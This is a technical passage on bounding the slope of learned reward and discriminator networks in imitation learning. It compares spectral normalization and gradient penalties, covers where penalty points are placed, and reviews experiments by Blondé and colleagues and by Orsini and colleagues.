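An upper bound alone cannot show how smooth a network is, so it helps to compute a lower bound too. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) obtains one from the largest gradient norm over a finite set of inputs. The true Lipschitz constant lies between the two bounds. A lower bound computed only on demonstrations may be far too low, just as sampling only points where both units are active would give 0.33 in this example.

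### Convolutions, activations and other layers

*Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (2021) notes that the spectral norm of a convolutional layer's linear part also limits the layer's slope, but is harder to compute. Miyato and colleagues flatten the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and one column per kernel weight, then normalize that matrix. This controls how much the layer can stretch one patch of an image. But the patches overlap, so a pixel contributes to several outputs, and the whole layer can stretch an image by a factor of more than 1.

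A 3×3 kernel with stride 1 covers each pixel up to nine times, so the convolution's norm can be up to √9 = 3 times the norm of its flattened matrix. For a 4×4 kernel with stride 2, the factor is √4 = 2. Miyato and colleagues acknowledge that stride and padding change the norm by a fixed factor. Their standard discriminator has four layers of the first kind and three of the second, so even if every flattened matrix has a norm of exactly 1, the guaranteed bound is 3⁴·2³ = 648. Training may never produce a slope near 648, but anyone who needs a guarantee for an image-based reward should run power iteration on the convolution itself, at the actual image size.

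Activations with slopes above 1 also raise the Lipschitz bound. *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) includes the activation's Lipschitz constant once per layer in the product. The steepest slope of GELU is about 1.13, so three hidden GELU layers raise the bound to 1.44. Leaky ReLU and tanh don't raise it because their slopes never exceed 1.

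Other common components can also break the bound. A residual connection outputs x + g(x), so its slope can reach 2 even if g has a slope of at most 1. Layer normalization divides by the standard deviation of a layer's features, which can be very small, so its slope can be large. Bjorck and colleagues use both in their networks and also leave the first and last linear layers unnormalized. Their method therefore does not give the network a Lipschitz constant of 1, though it may well make training more stable.

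### Choosing a constant other than 1

Multiplying the normalized network's output by K changes its Lipschitz bound to K. This has to happen during training, because multiplying a finished reward by a positive constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and so cannot remove an incentive to exploit the reward.

For a discriminator, the distance between expert and non-expert data suggests a minimum for K. Suppose the closest expert and non-expert points are 0.5 apart, and the discriminator should output D = 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. Their logits must then differ by 2·ln 9, or about 4.4, so K must be at least 8.8. With K = 1, the best symmetric outputs are 0.56 and 0.44. In practice K must be larger than the minimum, because normalized networks are rarely as steep as K allows. But a larger K also allows larger overestimates away from the data.

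Miyato and colleagues also tried splitting each layer into a normalized matrix and a trainable scale, and found that this improved image generation. In a reward network, a trainable scale removes the fixed Lipschitz bound, since training can increase the scale whenever that lowers the loss. The final scales still give a valid bound, but its value depends on training instead of being set in advance.

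### Why the bound holds at unvisited states

The product bound depends only on the weights, which are the same at every input, so it holds even in states that neither the expert nor any policy has visited. Miyato and colleagues make this argument for spectral normalization. They point out that penalties on samples, such as gradient penalties, cannot regularize a discriminator outside the support of the data without some heuristic for choosing other points.

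The division also changes how training affects units that are inactive on the data. In the cart example, the peaked network and the very steep one both have the form max(0, x) + c·max(0, x − 1), with c = −2 and c = 1000 respectively. Without normalization, the demonstrations cannot change c. Normalizing the output layer divides its weights by √(1 + c²), so c affects the output on the demonstrations too. If fitting them requires a steeper reward than the network currently gives, moving c towards zero now reduces the loss.

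This removes the steep network's dangerous climb, but it removes the peaked network's descent past the dock in the same way. At c = 0, both become the climbing network. Spectral normalization therefore limits how fast the reward rises outside the data, but it can favour a reward that keeps rising.

### What the bound costs

A normalized ReLU network cannot represent every function that satisfies the slope limit K. With a single input and one hidden layer, each hidden unit adds the product of its input and output weights to the slope only when it is active. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of these products sum to at most the product of the two layers' norms, so the slope can't change by more than K between any two points.

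With K = 1, the cart's reward can rise to the dock at slope 1 and then level off, or it can rise and fall at slope 0.5. It cannot rise and then fall at slope 1, as the peaked network does. That shape requires K = 2, which also allows the reward to climb at slope 2. A reward that drops soon after the edge of the data therefore needs a larger K than one that keeps climbing at the same slope.

Signals also weaken as they pass through the layers. In a wide square matrix of independent random weights, the largest singular value is about twice the factor by which the matrix stretches a typical vector. Dividing the matrix by that value therefore leaves a typical signal at about half its length, and a ReLU reduces the length by a further factor of about 0.71. Four such hidden layers reduce the signal to about 1.6 percent of its original length, and gradients shrink by a similar amount during backpropagation.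 The output of a deep normalized network may therefore barely change with its input at the start of training, though training can recover some of the signal by aligning the layers.

An alternative, *orthonormal regularization*, pushes all singular values towards 1 instead of limiting only the largest. This preserves more of the signal, but also retains features that do not help. Miyato and colleagues found that image quality fell with orthonormal regularization as they widened the final layer, but not with spectral normalization. They also argue against normalizing each row of the matrix separately, because this fixes the sum of the squared singular values and so tends to concentrate the matrix on a single direction.

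A more basic limitation is that the constrained discriminator cannot fit sharp edges in the true reward. Suppose that good and bad states on either side of an edge are 0.1 apart. With K = 1, their logits can differ by at most 0.1, so the best symmetric discriminator outputs are about 0.51 and 0.49. The average classification loss is then 0.668, barely below the 0.693 from random guessing, and more training cannot lower it. The policy loses at most 0.1 in logit reward per step by staying on the wrong side.

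A small difference between rewards can still determine the best policy, but noise in the value estimates may obscure that difference. Some algorithms, such as Soft Actor-Critic, also add a bonus for random actions, so a weaker reward leads to a more random policy unless the bonus shrinks too.

Spectral normalization adds little computation. On 32×32 images, Miyato and colleagues report that it takes 10 to 20 percent more computing time than row-by-row weight normalization and considerably less than a gradient penalty.

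### From the logit to the reward

Spectral normalization usually bounds the slope of a discriminator's logit h, whereas the policy maximizes a reward computed from h or from the probability D. The sigmoid function, which converts h to D, has a derivative of D(1 − D), so the chain rule gives the following slopes for the three common rewards:

| Reward | Slope with respect to h | Limit if h has slope at most k | Limit if D has slope at most k |
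|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | D | k | k/(1 − D) |
| log D | 1 − D | k | k/D |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1 | k | k/(D(1 − D)) |

A Lipschitz bound on the logit therefore also holds for all three rewards, while the effect of a bound on D depends on the reward and on the value of D. At D = 0.01, a Lipschitz bound of k on D limits the slope of −log(1 − D) to 1.01k, but allows slopes up to 100k for log D and 101k for log D − log(1 − D).

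Blondé and colleagues, who constrain D with a gradient penalty, use these limits to explain why log D performed poorly in their imitation experiments. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the policy's behaviour from the expert's and gives it a D close to 0. This makes the limit on the slope of log D very large just when a smooth reward would help the policy most. The limit for −log(1 − D) is close to k then, and rises to 2k as the policy approaches the ideal end state, D = 0.5.

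The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The slope of log D is (1 − D) times the slope of the logit, so the reward is steep near D = 0 only if the logit is steep there. A bound on D allows a steep logit but does not cause one. Testing the explanation would require measuring the logit's slope on early policy data. Another possible explanation is log D's bias towards ending episodes early. When Blondé and colleagues compared −log(1 − D) with the logit reward, the gap between them narrowed on HalfCheetah, the only task in which the robot cannot end an episode early. Early endings therefore probably account for part of that gap.

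Their reassurance about −log(1 − D) also depends on the discriminator continuing to learn, which keeps D away from 1. A policy trained on a frozen reward moves toward states where D is close to 1, and as D approaches 1, the limit on the reward's slope, k/(1 − D), grows to infinity. The slope limit for a frozen discriminator should therefore apply to the logit.

### Recent use in imitation and reward learning

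In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) apply spectral normalization to a discriminator that judges pairs of successive states, and use its logit as the reward. Their system samples many action sequences instead of training a policy. It predicts their outcomes with a dynamics model and scores them with the learned reward and a value network. The discriminator is small, with two hidden layers of 32 leaky ReLU units. The paper reports that normalizing it appeared to improve stability and performance, but gives no figures. Normalizing the value network made no noticeable difference.

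To test the learned reward outside its training data, they trained a simulated car on four demonstrations and then started it at random positions in a 40-by-40-metre square, much of it far from any demonstration. The planner reached high rewards from more of these positions than a policy trained by standard adversarial imitation. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalization, because the two systems also differ in how they choose actions.

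When Han and colleagues removed the value network and planned with the discriminator alone, many cars that started facing the wrong way drove randomly and never returned to the expert's states. The discriminator gave them too little signal to find the way back, and bounding its slope does not add that signal.

The same work describes a case where a slope bound may do harm. A real robot car had driven clockwise in its demonstration, yet the agents sometimes drove counter-clockwise during training. Han and colleagues suspect that sensor noise blurred successive states, which were only 50 milliseconds apart. A slope bound also makes the two directions hard to distinguish. At 1 metre per second, the car moves 5 centimetres between states, so swapping the two positions changes the discriminator's input by about 7 centimetres. With positions in metres and a slope bound of 1, the swap can change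 the reward by at most 0.07. Giving the discriminator the change in position as a separately scaled input would allow a larger difference in reward.

Bjorck and colleagues applied spectral normalization to the policy and critic networks instead of the reward. On 15 simulated control tasks with image inputs, their deep networks often failed without it because gradients grew during training, but learned fairly reliably with it. These results support using spectral normalization to stabilize training. However, the researchers measured performance while the agent was still collecting data, and did not use a frozen reward or a fixed dataset to test how the networks extrapolate.

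For reward models built on language models, normalizing the weight matrices does not bound the slope of the whole network. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so its slope can grow with the size of the input even when every matrix has norm 1. Normalizing only the final layer, which turns the language model's features into a reward, limits how fast the reward changes with those features, but a small edit to the text can still change the features by a large amount.

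## Gradient penalties and the choice of where to apply them

Gradient penalties limit the slope through the training loss instead of the weight matrices. In the notation of Blondé and colleagues, the general form is

$$\lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \zeta}\left[\left(\|\nabla_x D(x)\| - k\right)^2\right]$$

Here ∇ₓD(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, k is the target for the norm of that gradient, λ is the weight of the penalty, and ζ (zeta) is the distribution that supplies the points. This *two-sided* form penalizes slopes on either side of k. The *one-sided* form penalizes only slopes above it:

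$$\lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \zeta}\left[\max\left(0,\; \|\nabla_x D(x)\| - k\right)^2\right]$$

The two-sided form can do harm outside the data. Suppose we put penalty points past the dock in the cart example, with k = 1. A reward that levels off at the dock has a slope of 0 at these points, so its penalty is 1 per point, the same as for a reward with a slope of 2. The climbing network has a slope of exactly 1, so its penalty is 0. The one-sided form gives both the level reward and the climbing network a penalty of 0, so it at least doesn't favour climbing.

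### One training step

For a discriminator, one update goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of expert inputs and a batch of comparison inputs, and compute the usual classification loss.
2. Choose the penalty points. In the most common version, pair each expert input x with a comparison input y, draw a random number u between 0 and 1, and take the point ux + (1 − u)y.
3. Run the network on these points and differentiate its output with respect to the *input*.
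4. Compute the penalty from the norms of those gradients, multiply it by λ and add it to the loss.
5. Differentiate the total with respect to the *weights*, and update them.

Step 5 differentiates the gradient from step 3, so the software has to record how it computed that gradient. In PyTorch, `create_graph=True` does this. If the code detaches the gradient, the penalty still appears in the logged loss but has no effect on the weights.

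A network with one hidden unit, v·max(0, wx), has slope vw = 2 at x = 0.5 when w = 2 and v = 1. A two-sided penalty with k = 1 applied at that point is (2 − 1)² = 1. Its derivative is 2(vw − 1)v = 2 with respect to w and 2(vw − 1)w = 4 with respect to v. With λ = 10 and a learning rate of 0.01, one gradient descent step on the penalty alone lowers w to 1.8 and v to 0.6, which reduces the slope to 1.08.

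When x is negative, the unit's output and both derivatives are zero. In the cart example, penalty points between 0 and 1 therefore influence the reward past the dock no more than the demonstrations do.

Second derivatives also restrict the choice of activation. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, had no trouble with ReLU, whose slope jumps at a single point, but couldn't train networks with ELU units until they replaced ELU with a very similar but smoother function. They also left out batch normalization, which makes the output for one input depend on the rest of the batch, so a gradient taken one input at a time no longer describes the network. They recommend layer normalization instead.

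### From image generators to imitation

The penalty began as a fix for the *Wasserstein GAN*, an image generator trained against a network called a critic. The critic estimates the Kantorovich distance between real and generated images (this literature calls it the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance). That distance equals the largest gap between average output on real images and on generated ones that any critic can reach if its slope never exceeds 1. If the slope were unlimited, the gap could grow without bound.

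The original Wasserstein GAN enforced the limit by clipping every weight to a small range. Gulrajani and colleagues found that clipped critics learned functions that were much too simple, and that in 12-layer networks the gradients either exploded or vanished, depending on the clipping range. They replaced clipping with a two-sided penalty with k = 1 and λ = 10. Of 200 randomly chosen architectures, 189 reached an image-quality score of 5 with the penalty, compared with 42 under standard GAN training.

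They put the penalty points on straight lines between real and generated images because of a theorem about the ideal critic. The theorem concerns the plan that turns one distribution into the other by moving probability the least average distance. If this plan moves probability from y to x, the ideal critic has a slope of exactly 1 all along the line between them. Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (2017) object in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* that the theorem covers only pairs matched by this plan, whereas the algorithm pairs images at random.

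A small example shows what can go wrong. Let the expert's states be 0 and 10 and the policy's states 1 and 11. The cheapest plan matches 0 with 1 and 10 with 11. Now compare two critics that are straight between these states:

| State | Level critic | Rising critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (expert) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (policy) | 0 | 0 |
| 10 (expert) | 1 | 9 |
| 11 (policy) | 0 | 8 |

Both critics achieve the largest possible gap between the expert and policy averages, which is 1. But random pairing also puts penalty points between 1 and 10, where the level critic has a slope of only 1/9 and incurs a penalty of (8/9)² = 0.79 per point, while the rising critic incurs none. The two-sided penalty therefore favours the rising critic, which gives the policy's state at 11 eight times as much reward as the expert's state at 0. A one-sided penalty would be the same for both critics.

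Kostrikov and colleagues introduced the penalty to imitation learning because a discriminator trained on a replay buffer can easily overfit. They kept the ordinary classification loss, for which earlier work on image generators had also found the penalty useful. The theorem doesn't cover that loss, so the theory doesn't require a slope of 1 along these lines in imitation learning, though the convention works in practice.

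### Where the points go

The choice of ζ decides which unvisited states the penalty constrains.

**Lines between expert and policy data.** Penalizing the gradient along these lines assumes that the reward changes gradually from the policy's behavior to the expert's. The penalized points all lie in the *convex hull* of the two datasets, the smallest convex region that contains both, so the penalty does not limit the slope outside it. In high dimensions, most of the hull's interior is also far from any line sampled in training.

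**Noise around expert data.** Kodali and colleagues noticed that image generators often collapse, producing the same few images repeatedly, when the discriminator has very steep gradients around some of the real images. Their method, DRAGAN, adds Gaussian noise to real data and penalizes the discriminator when its slope at the noisy points differs from a target. They first tried a target of 0 but found it brittle, because weighting the penalty too heavily made the discriminator give a real image and its noisy copy the same score. They settled on a target of 1, and warn that the method relies on noisy copies usually not being realistic data.

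A target of 1 is awkward for rewards, because a slope of 1 at an expert state means that the reward rises in some direction as the policy departs from the expert. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) notes that DRAGAN encourages a discriminator that is close to linear around the data, and a linear reward keeps rising on one side. The cart's climbing network fits this description. The penalty also leaves states beyond the reach of the noise unconstrained.

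Blondé and colleagues introduced NAGARD as a mirror image of DRAGAN. It applies the gradient penalty at points sampled by adding noise to the policy's data, which smooths the reward around the policy's recent behavior. The reward remains unconstrained at states far from that data, which can include the expert's states early in training.

**Penalizing expert data alone, with a target of 0,** sets ζ to the demonstrations and pushes the reward to be flat there. This assumes that small departures from the expert do little harm. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) proved that training with simplified penalties of this kind, on real data only or on generated data only, converges when it starts near the solution. On a simple example, neither DRAGAN nor the line-based penalty converged. A two-sided penalty with a target of 1 would cause trouble when the policy matches the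 expert, because the ideal discriminator then outputs 0.5 everywhere and the penalty penalizes that flatness.

This placement constrains the reward least, since even points right next to the data are unpenalized. For the cart, the reward 1 + 1000·max(0, x − 1.1) is flat at every demonstrated position but reaches 8,901 at x = 10.

The zero-target penalty is nonetheless popular for legged robots and animated characters. *AMP* (2021), short for adversarial motion priors, trains simulated characters to move in the style of recorded motion clips. It tested disabling one component at a time and found that the gradient penalty mattered most, making training more stable and learning substantially faster. The characters practised in simulation throughout training, so the discriminator could correct its mistakes on fresh policy data.

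| Penalty points | Assumption about the reward | States with no constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Lines from policy to expert data | Changes gradually between the two | Outside the convex hull, and between the lines |
| Noise around expert data | Changes gradually near the expert | Beyond the reach of the noise |
| Noise around policy data | Changes gradually near recent behaviour | Beyond the reach of the noise, perhaps including the expert's states |
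| Expert data, target 0 | Flat at the expert's states | Everything except the demonstrations |

### The placement experiment

Blondé and colleagues directly compared three of these choices: lines, noise around the expert and noise around the policy. They tested them on an inverted double pendulum, the easiest task, and four harder simulated robots, including Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Every method used ten demonstrations of roughly 50 transitions each, a target of 1 and λ = 10. They ran each method with five random seeds for 48 hours on 16 parallel workers.

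All three penalties closed most of the gap to expert performance in almost every task. The line-based penalty gave clearly higher returns in the four harder tasks. It was also steadier near the end of training, when both noise-based penalties became unstable, most visibly in Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

Their explanation is that the line-based penalty builds what they call *reward pathways*. The reward rises gradually along each line from the policy's states to the expert's, so a policy that follows the line receives slightly more at every step. As the policy improves, the lines get shorter, and the penalty concentrates on the remaining region between the policy's states and the expert's. The noise stays the same size, so late in training most noisy points land in places the policy has no reason to visit, and very few land between it and the expert.

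They also measured how well the slope limit held at the states the policy actually visited. Their score is exp(−max(0, ‖∇D‖ − 1)²), which is 1 where the limit holds and close to 0 where the slope is far above it. The line-based penalty scored close to 1 in every task. The noise-based penalties settled between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the task, and training without a penalty scored near 0.

I would expect that result from the pathway explanation, but it also fits a duller one: the noise was simply too large.

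The noise had a variance of 10, or a standard deviation of 3.2 in every coordinate, while the observations were clipped to lie between −5 and 5. Two states drawn uniformly from that range would typically differ by 4.1 in each coordinate, so the noise moved points nearly as far as picking a new state at random. Blondé and colleagues acknowledge that the noise was large and that it made the two noise-based penalties practically equivalent. They took the value from Kodali and colleagues, who describe theirs as small pixel-level noise. A standard deviation of 3.2 is small if pixel values run from 0 to 255. The experiment therefore shows that the line-based penalty beats penalties that use very diffuse noise, but not whether it beats those that use noise matched to the scale of the states. On images, the ranking was different. Across 100 random architectures, DRAGAN's average quality score was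 3.70 and the line-based penalty's was 3.49.

The hyperparameter list also complicates the comparison, because it gives spectral normalization as the discriminator's default. If spectral normalization had kept the logit's slope at or below 1, the slope of D could not have exceeded 0.25, and the limit of 1 would have held without any penalty. But the slope was far above that limit in the runs without a penalty, so spectral normalization was probably off in those runs, or wasn't bounding the slope.

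### What changes offline

The pathway explanation depends on fresh policy data. When an online policy drifts away from the demonstrations, the new states it visits enter the replay buffer and become endpoints of new lines, so the penalty also applies along lines to those states. In offline training, the endpoints are fixed. The lines can connect the demonstrations to one another or to a second dataset of lower-quality behaviour, but not to unrecorded states.

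Suppose the cart's demonstrations cover positions from 0 to 1 and a second dataset covers 0 to 0.6. Points interpolated between the two datasets all lie between 0 and 1, so a penalty applied at those points does not constrain the reward's slope elsewhere. A policy trained on the frozen reward can still drive the cart to x = 10, where the reward may be arbitrary even if the logged penalty is at its minimum.

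In higher dimensions, a policy doesn't need to go far to leave the convex hull of the recorded states. Take 50 recorded states with 17 independent coordinates, and draw one more state from the same distribution. The chance that a given coordinate falls within its recorded range is 49/51, so the chance that all 17 do is (49/51)¹⁷, or about 51 percent. About half of all new states fall outside the box formed by the recorded ranges, and even more fall outside the convex hull, which lies inside the box. Real coordinates depend on one another, which can keep more states inside, but a policy optimized for reward doesn't draw its states from the data's distribution, which can push more of them outside.

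When a reward is trained online and then frozen, its last updates penalize the slope only in a small region, because the lines between expert and policy samples shrink as the policy approaches the expert. The replay buffer slows this shrinkage, but eventually nothing keeps the reward smooth further out, where a newly initialized policy would start.

There are three ways to get penalty points beyond the recorded data:

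- **Run the policy in a learned dynamics model** and draw lines to the states it predicts. The penalty then follows the policy again, as long as the reward keeps training alongside it. But the points are only as good as the model. If the model wrongly predicts that the cart stops at x = 1.5, the lines stop there too.
- **Add noise to the demonstrations.** This needs no policy data at all, an advantage that Kodali and colleagues claim for DRAGAN in applications beyond image generation. The scale of the noise then decides how far out the constraint reaches.
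- **Sample from the whole physical range of the inputs.** This can't cover a high-dimensional space densely, but a ReLU network has the same slope throughout each of its linear regions. Both of the cart's networks are straight past the dock, so one penalty point at x = 5 acts on the slope at x = 100 as well.

The target matters more for such distant points than for points on lines. A one-sided penalty with k = 1 still lets the cart's reward climb at slope 1. A target of 0 pushes the reward towards a constant past the dock, which removes the incentive to overshoot but gives the cart no reason to stop. Blondé and colleagues' experiments were all online, so they provide no evidence about these options.

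### Choosing the target, the weight and the input scale

| Source | Penalty points | Target k | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and colleagues | Lines | 1 | 10 |
| Kodali and colleagues | Noise around real data, variance about 10 | 1 | About 10 |
| Blondé and colleagues | Lines (their default) | 1 | 10 |
| Li and colleagues | Demonstrations only | 0 | 5, with 0.5 on the main loss |

The last row comes from *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* by Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022). They carried a small four-legged robot by hand through motions such as a backflip and recorded only the movement of its body. They then trained a policy in simulation, and it performed the backflip on the real robot.

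The target and the weight have to suit each other. Suppose an expert point and a policy point are 1 apart, the logit changes at a constant rate between them, and a two-sided penalty applies to the logit's slope along the line. Minimizing the classification loss plus the penalty gives:

| Target k | Weight λ | Slope of the logit | D at the expert point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.02 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.9 | 0.92 |
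| 0 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.503 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.91 |

At λ = 10, the penalty keeps the slope close to its target, so a target of 0 removes almost all of the difference in reward between expert and policy. This agrees with the grid search by Blondé and colleagues, in which a target of 0 on the lines worked badly unless λ was very small, while a target of 1 did worse with smaller values of λ. They tried values from 0.001 to 10, and the slope limit held at practically every state the policy visited only when λ was 10. A target of 0 causes less trouble when the penalty is applied only at demonstrations, because the reward can still decrease between the expert's states and the policy's.

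Whether the penalty was one-sided or two-sided made little difference in either field. Gulrajani and colleagues found that the two-sided form won 100 comparisons to 77, a difference that was not statistically significant. Blondé and colleagues found similar returns with both. The one-sided form is safer for points outside the data because it doesn't penalize a reward for levelling off.

The effect of a target of 1 also depends on which output is penalized. The probability D can't change by more than 1, so its average slope along a line of length 5 is at most 0.2. D therefore can't meet a two-sided target of 1 all along that line unless it oscillates or also changes in directions perpendicular to the line. For a reward that will be frozen, the penalty should apply to the logit, for the same reason that a slope limit should.

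Rescaling the inputs changes the effect of all these settings. If we multiply every input by 10, the two points in the example are 10 apart, and a slope of 1 allows a logit gap of 10, enough for D = 0.993 at the expert point. The same λ and k then barely constrain the discriminator. Code that standardizes inputs inside the network should also specify whether the gradient is taken with respect to the raw or the standardized input, because the two gradients differ in each coordinate by a factor of that coordinate's standard deviation.

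Rescaling the reward afterwards can also undo the limit on its slope. Li and colleagues train with a Wasserstein loss, whose output is unbounded, and a penalty on the demonstrations alone doesn't stop the gap between expert and policy from growing. They therefore also penalize the size of the weights, and normalize the reward to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 during policy training. If the raw reward has a standard deviation of 0.01, normalization multiplies every slope by 100, so a limit on the raw network does little to constrain the reward that the policy receives.

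The learned reward's slope needs to be measured whatever the penalty settings. In *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) report that standard methods failed to enforce the Lipschitz constraint in their experiments.

If the penalty is too weak, slopes at freshly sampled points are well above k, which shows up in the upper percentiles before it shows up in the average. The discriminator also separates its training data almost perfectly, with D close to 0 or 1, but does noticeably worse on held-out demonstrations. If the penalty is too strong, the classification loss stays near 0.693, the value for random guessing, and expert behaviour receives barely more reward than poor behaviour. For a frozen reward, the most informative slopes are at the states the trained policy visits in simulation or in a dynamics model. If slopes exceed k there but not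 at the points where the penalty was applied, the policy has moved to states that the penalty never covered.

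## What experiments in adversarial imitation found about smoothness

Two studies tested whether smoothing the learned reward improves imitation, and their conclusions conflict. Blondé and colleagues concluded that an agent learning from a replay buffer needs a gradient penalty to learn anything useful. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents and got excellent results without a regularizer on four of the same simulated robots.

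### One configuration, with and without a penalty

The main agent of Blondé and colleagues has a deterministic policy and a critic. It is *off-policy*, meaning it learns from a buffer of past experience, not just from the latest policy's behaviour. They started from the same base configuration as in their comparison of penalty placements and changed one component at a time.

Without a gradient penalty, the agent collected almost no reward. Spectral normalization helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped much more, but the agent still fell far short of the expert. With the gradient penalty, it came close to expert performance, and label smoothing then added little. The inverted double pendulum was the only task where the penalty made no substantial difference.

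The poor result with spectral normalization counts against their claim that smoothness is sufficient. Correct normalization keeps the slope of the logit, and therefore of the reward, at or below 1 everywhere, so the agent trained with it should have learned too. Perhaps the limit was too tight. A gradient penalty with a target of 1 on the probability D allows the logit a slope of 4 at D = 0.5, four times the limit under spectral normalization. But Orsini and colleagues also set the norm of every weight matrix to 1, and spectral normalization was their best regularizer. A tight limit can explain both results only if something else differed between the experiments, such as the scale of the inputs.

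Blondé and colleagues also trained *on-policy* agents, which learn only from the current policy's data. These agents reached peak performance even without the penalty. Adding it slowed them down on Ant and HalfCheetah but sped them up on Hopper, Walker2d and especially Humanoid, the hardest robot.

They attribute the difference to *bootstrapping*, in which the critic's training target includes its own estimate of the next state's value. An overfitted discriminator produces narrow peaks in the reward around the expert's samples. Bootstrapping passes those peaks on to the critic, and a deterministic policy then overfits to them. On-policy agents can add up actual rewards over long stretches of behaviour, which dilutes any single peak. If this is right, much of the penalty's benefit comes from making the critic easier to train.

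### A search over half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues trained each agent with a random combination of settings, including one of four reinforcement learning algorithms. Their first sweep covered 57 settings and over 120,000 agents. They then removed clearly poor options and ran a second sweep, which covered 43 settings and over 250,000 agents. Most of their conclusions come from the second sweep.

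They compared seven regularizers for the discriminator. Besides spectral normalization and the gradient penalty, these were:

- dropout, which switches off random units during training;
- weight decay, which shrinks all weights at every update;
- mixup, which trains on blends of two inputs and their labels;
- a bonus for uncertain predictions (the entropy bonus);
- the positive-unlabeled loss of Xu and Denil.

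Spectral normalization did best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay tied for second, only slightly behind. The ranking stayed the same when each regularizer used its own best settings.

| | Blondé and colleagues | Orsini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search | One base configuration | Random combinations of settings |
| Tasks | Six simulated robots | Ten: five walking robots and five robot-hand tasks |
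| Demonstrations | 10, synthetic | 11, synthetic or human |
| No regularizer | Almost no learning off-policy | Excellent on the four easiest tasks |
| Spectral normalization | Slight gain | Best overall |
| Gradient penalty | Near-expert | Level with dropout and weight decay |

In a final test with 30 random seeds and the best settings from the main sweep, regularizers brought little or no improvement on the four easiest tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant). Regularization mattered more on Humanoid and on the robot-hand tasks, in which a five-fingered hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail.

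### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies scored performance. Orsini and colleagues measured each agent's true return at ten points during training and averaged the results. For each regularizer, they then reported the 95th percentile across configurations, which someone trying 13 random configurations has about an even chance of reaching. This score would still be high if 94 percent of unregularized configurations failed and 6 percent worked well. It therefore shows what is achievable after tuning, whereas Blondé and colleagues show the effect of removing the penalty and changing nothing else.

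The discriminator's learning rate is one setting that needs to change. When the discriminator had no regularizer, Orsini and colleagues got the best results at a rate of 10⁻⁶, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rates for the policy. The entropy bonus and the positive-unlabeled loss, which change only the loss, also worked best at this rate. Performance with the other regularizers depended much less on the learning rate. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a very low rate acts as a regularizer when nothing inside the network is regularizing it.

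This substitute probably works only while the discriminator and the policy train together. A low learning rate limits how far the weights move in a given number of updates, so the discriminator is less likely to develop steep peaks before the policy changes. A low learning rate doesn't limit the slope of a discriminator trained to convergence on a fixed dataset.

Observation normalization, which rescales each input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, could help or hurt depending on the task, often by more than the choice of reward formula or learning algorithm. On Ant it interacted strongly with the regularizer. Some interaction is to be expected, since rescaling the inputs changes the effect of a slope limit. Blondé and colleagues normalized the inputs of the policy and critic but not those of the discriminator, because normalizing the discriminator's inputs mostly hurt performance.

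These differences can explain why the two studies got different results when training without a regularizer. They don't fully explain why spectral normalization did so badly in one study and so well in the other, because its performance in the larger study was not very sensitive to the learning rate.

The larger study also favoured a weaker gradient penalty, with a weight of 1 instead of the 10 that Blondé and colleagues used. A target gradient norm of 1 was slightly better than 0 on most tasks, but 0 was much better on the hammering task with human demonstrations.

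### Dropout and weight decay as substitutes

In a later revision of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout, weight decay and mixup also encourage smoothness, only less directly, which would mean that both studies support smooth rewards. But the larger study compared the regularizers by return, not by the slope of the learned reward, so its results don't show that they worked by making the reward smoother.

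The argument is weak for dropout. Blondé and colleagues cite a result that dropping a fraction r of the units multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − r. This applies to the original form of dropout, which scales the weights down after training. Most current software instead scales up the surviving units during training, so the factor disappears. In either form, training can enlarge the weights to compensate. The best dropout rates in the larger study were high, at 50 percent of inputs and 75 percent of hidden units, and may have helped simply by making it harder for the discriminator to memorize the demonstrations.

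Weight decay is more plausibly a smoothness constraint. Orsini and colleagues used the AdamW version, in which each update shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a coefficient λ. The best value was λ = 10, much larger than is usual in supervised learning. Apart from this decay, an update changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, so the decay cancels the largest such change when the weight is about 1/λ, or 0.1.

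For HalfCheetah, the discriminator has 23 inputs (17 state coordinates and 6 action coordinates). With one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and no weight above 0.1, its Lipschitz constant is at most

$$0.1\sqrt{23 \cdot 128} \times 0.1\sqrt{128} \approx 6.1$$

This limit is looser than spectral normalization's and holds only once the weights have settled, but it then applies at every input. Weight decay also shrinks units that are inactive on the data, such as the cart's max(0, x − 1). At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, it would halve that unit's weights about every 700 updates. Like spectral normalization, weight decay removes a helpful descent past the dock as well as a harmful climb.

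Han and colleagues found weight regularization useful on their real robot car, where it appeared to stabilize training and make it easier to choose a model for deployment. They didn't use it for their simulation results.

### Human demonstrations

Most imitation experiments use demonstrations from a trained agent because they are easy to generate. Orsini and colleagues also used human demonstrations for the door and hammer tasks, and regularization helped more with these than with synthetic ones. Smaller discriminators and lower learning rates worked better with human data, and the positive-unlabeled loss overtook spectral normalization on both tasks.

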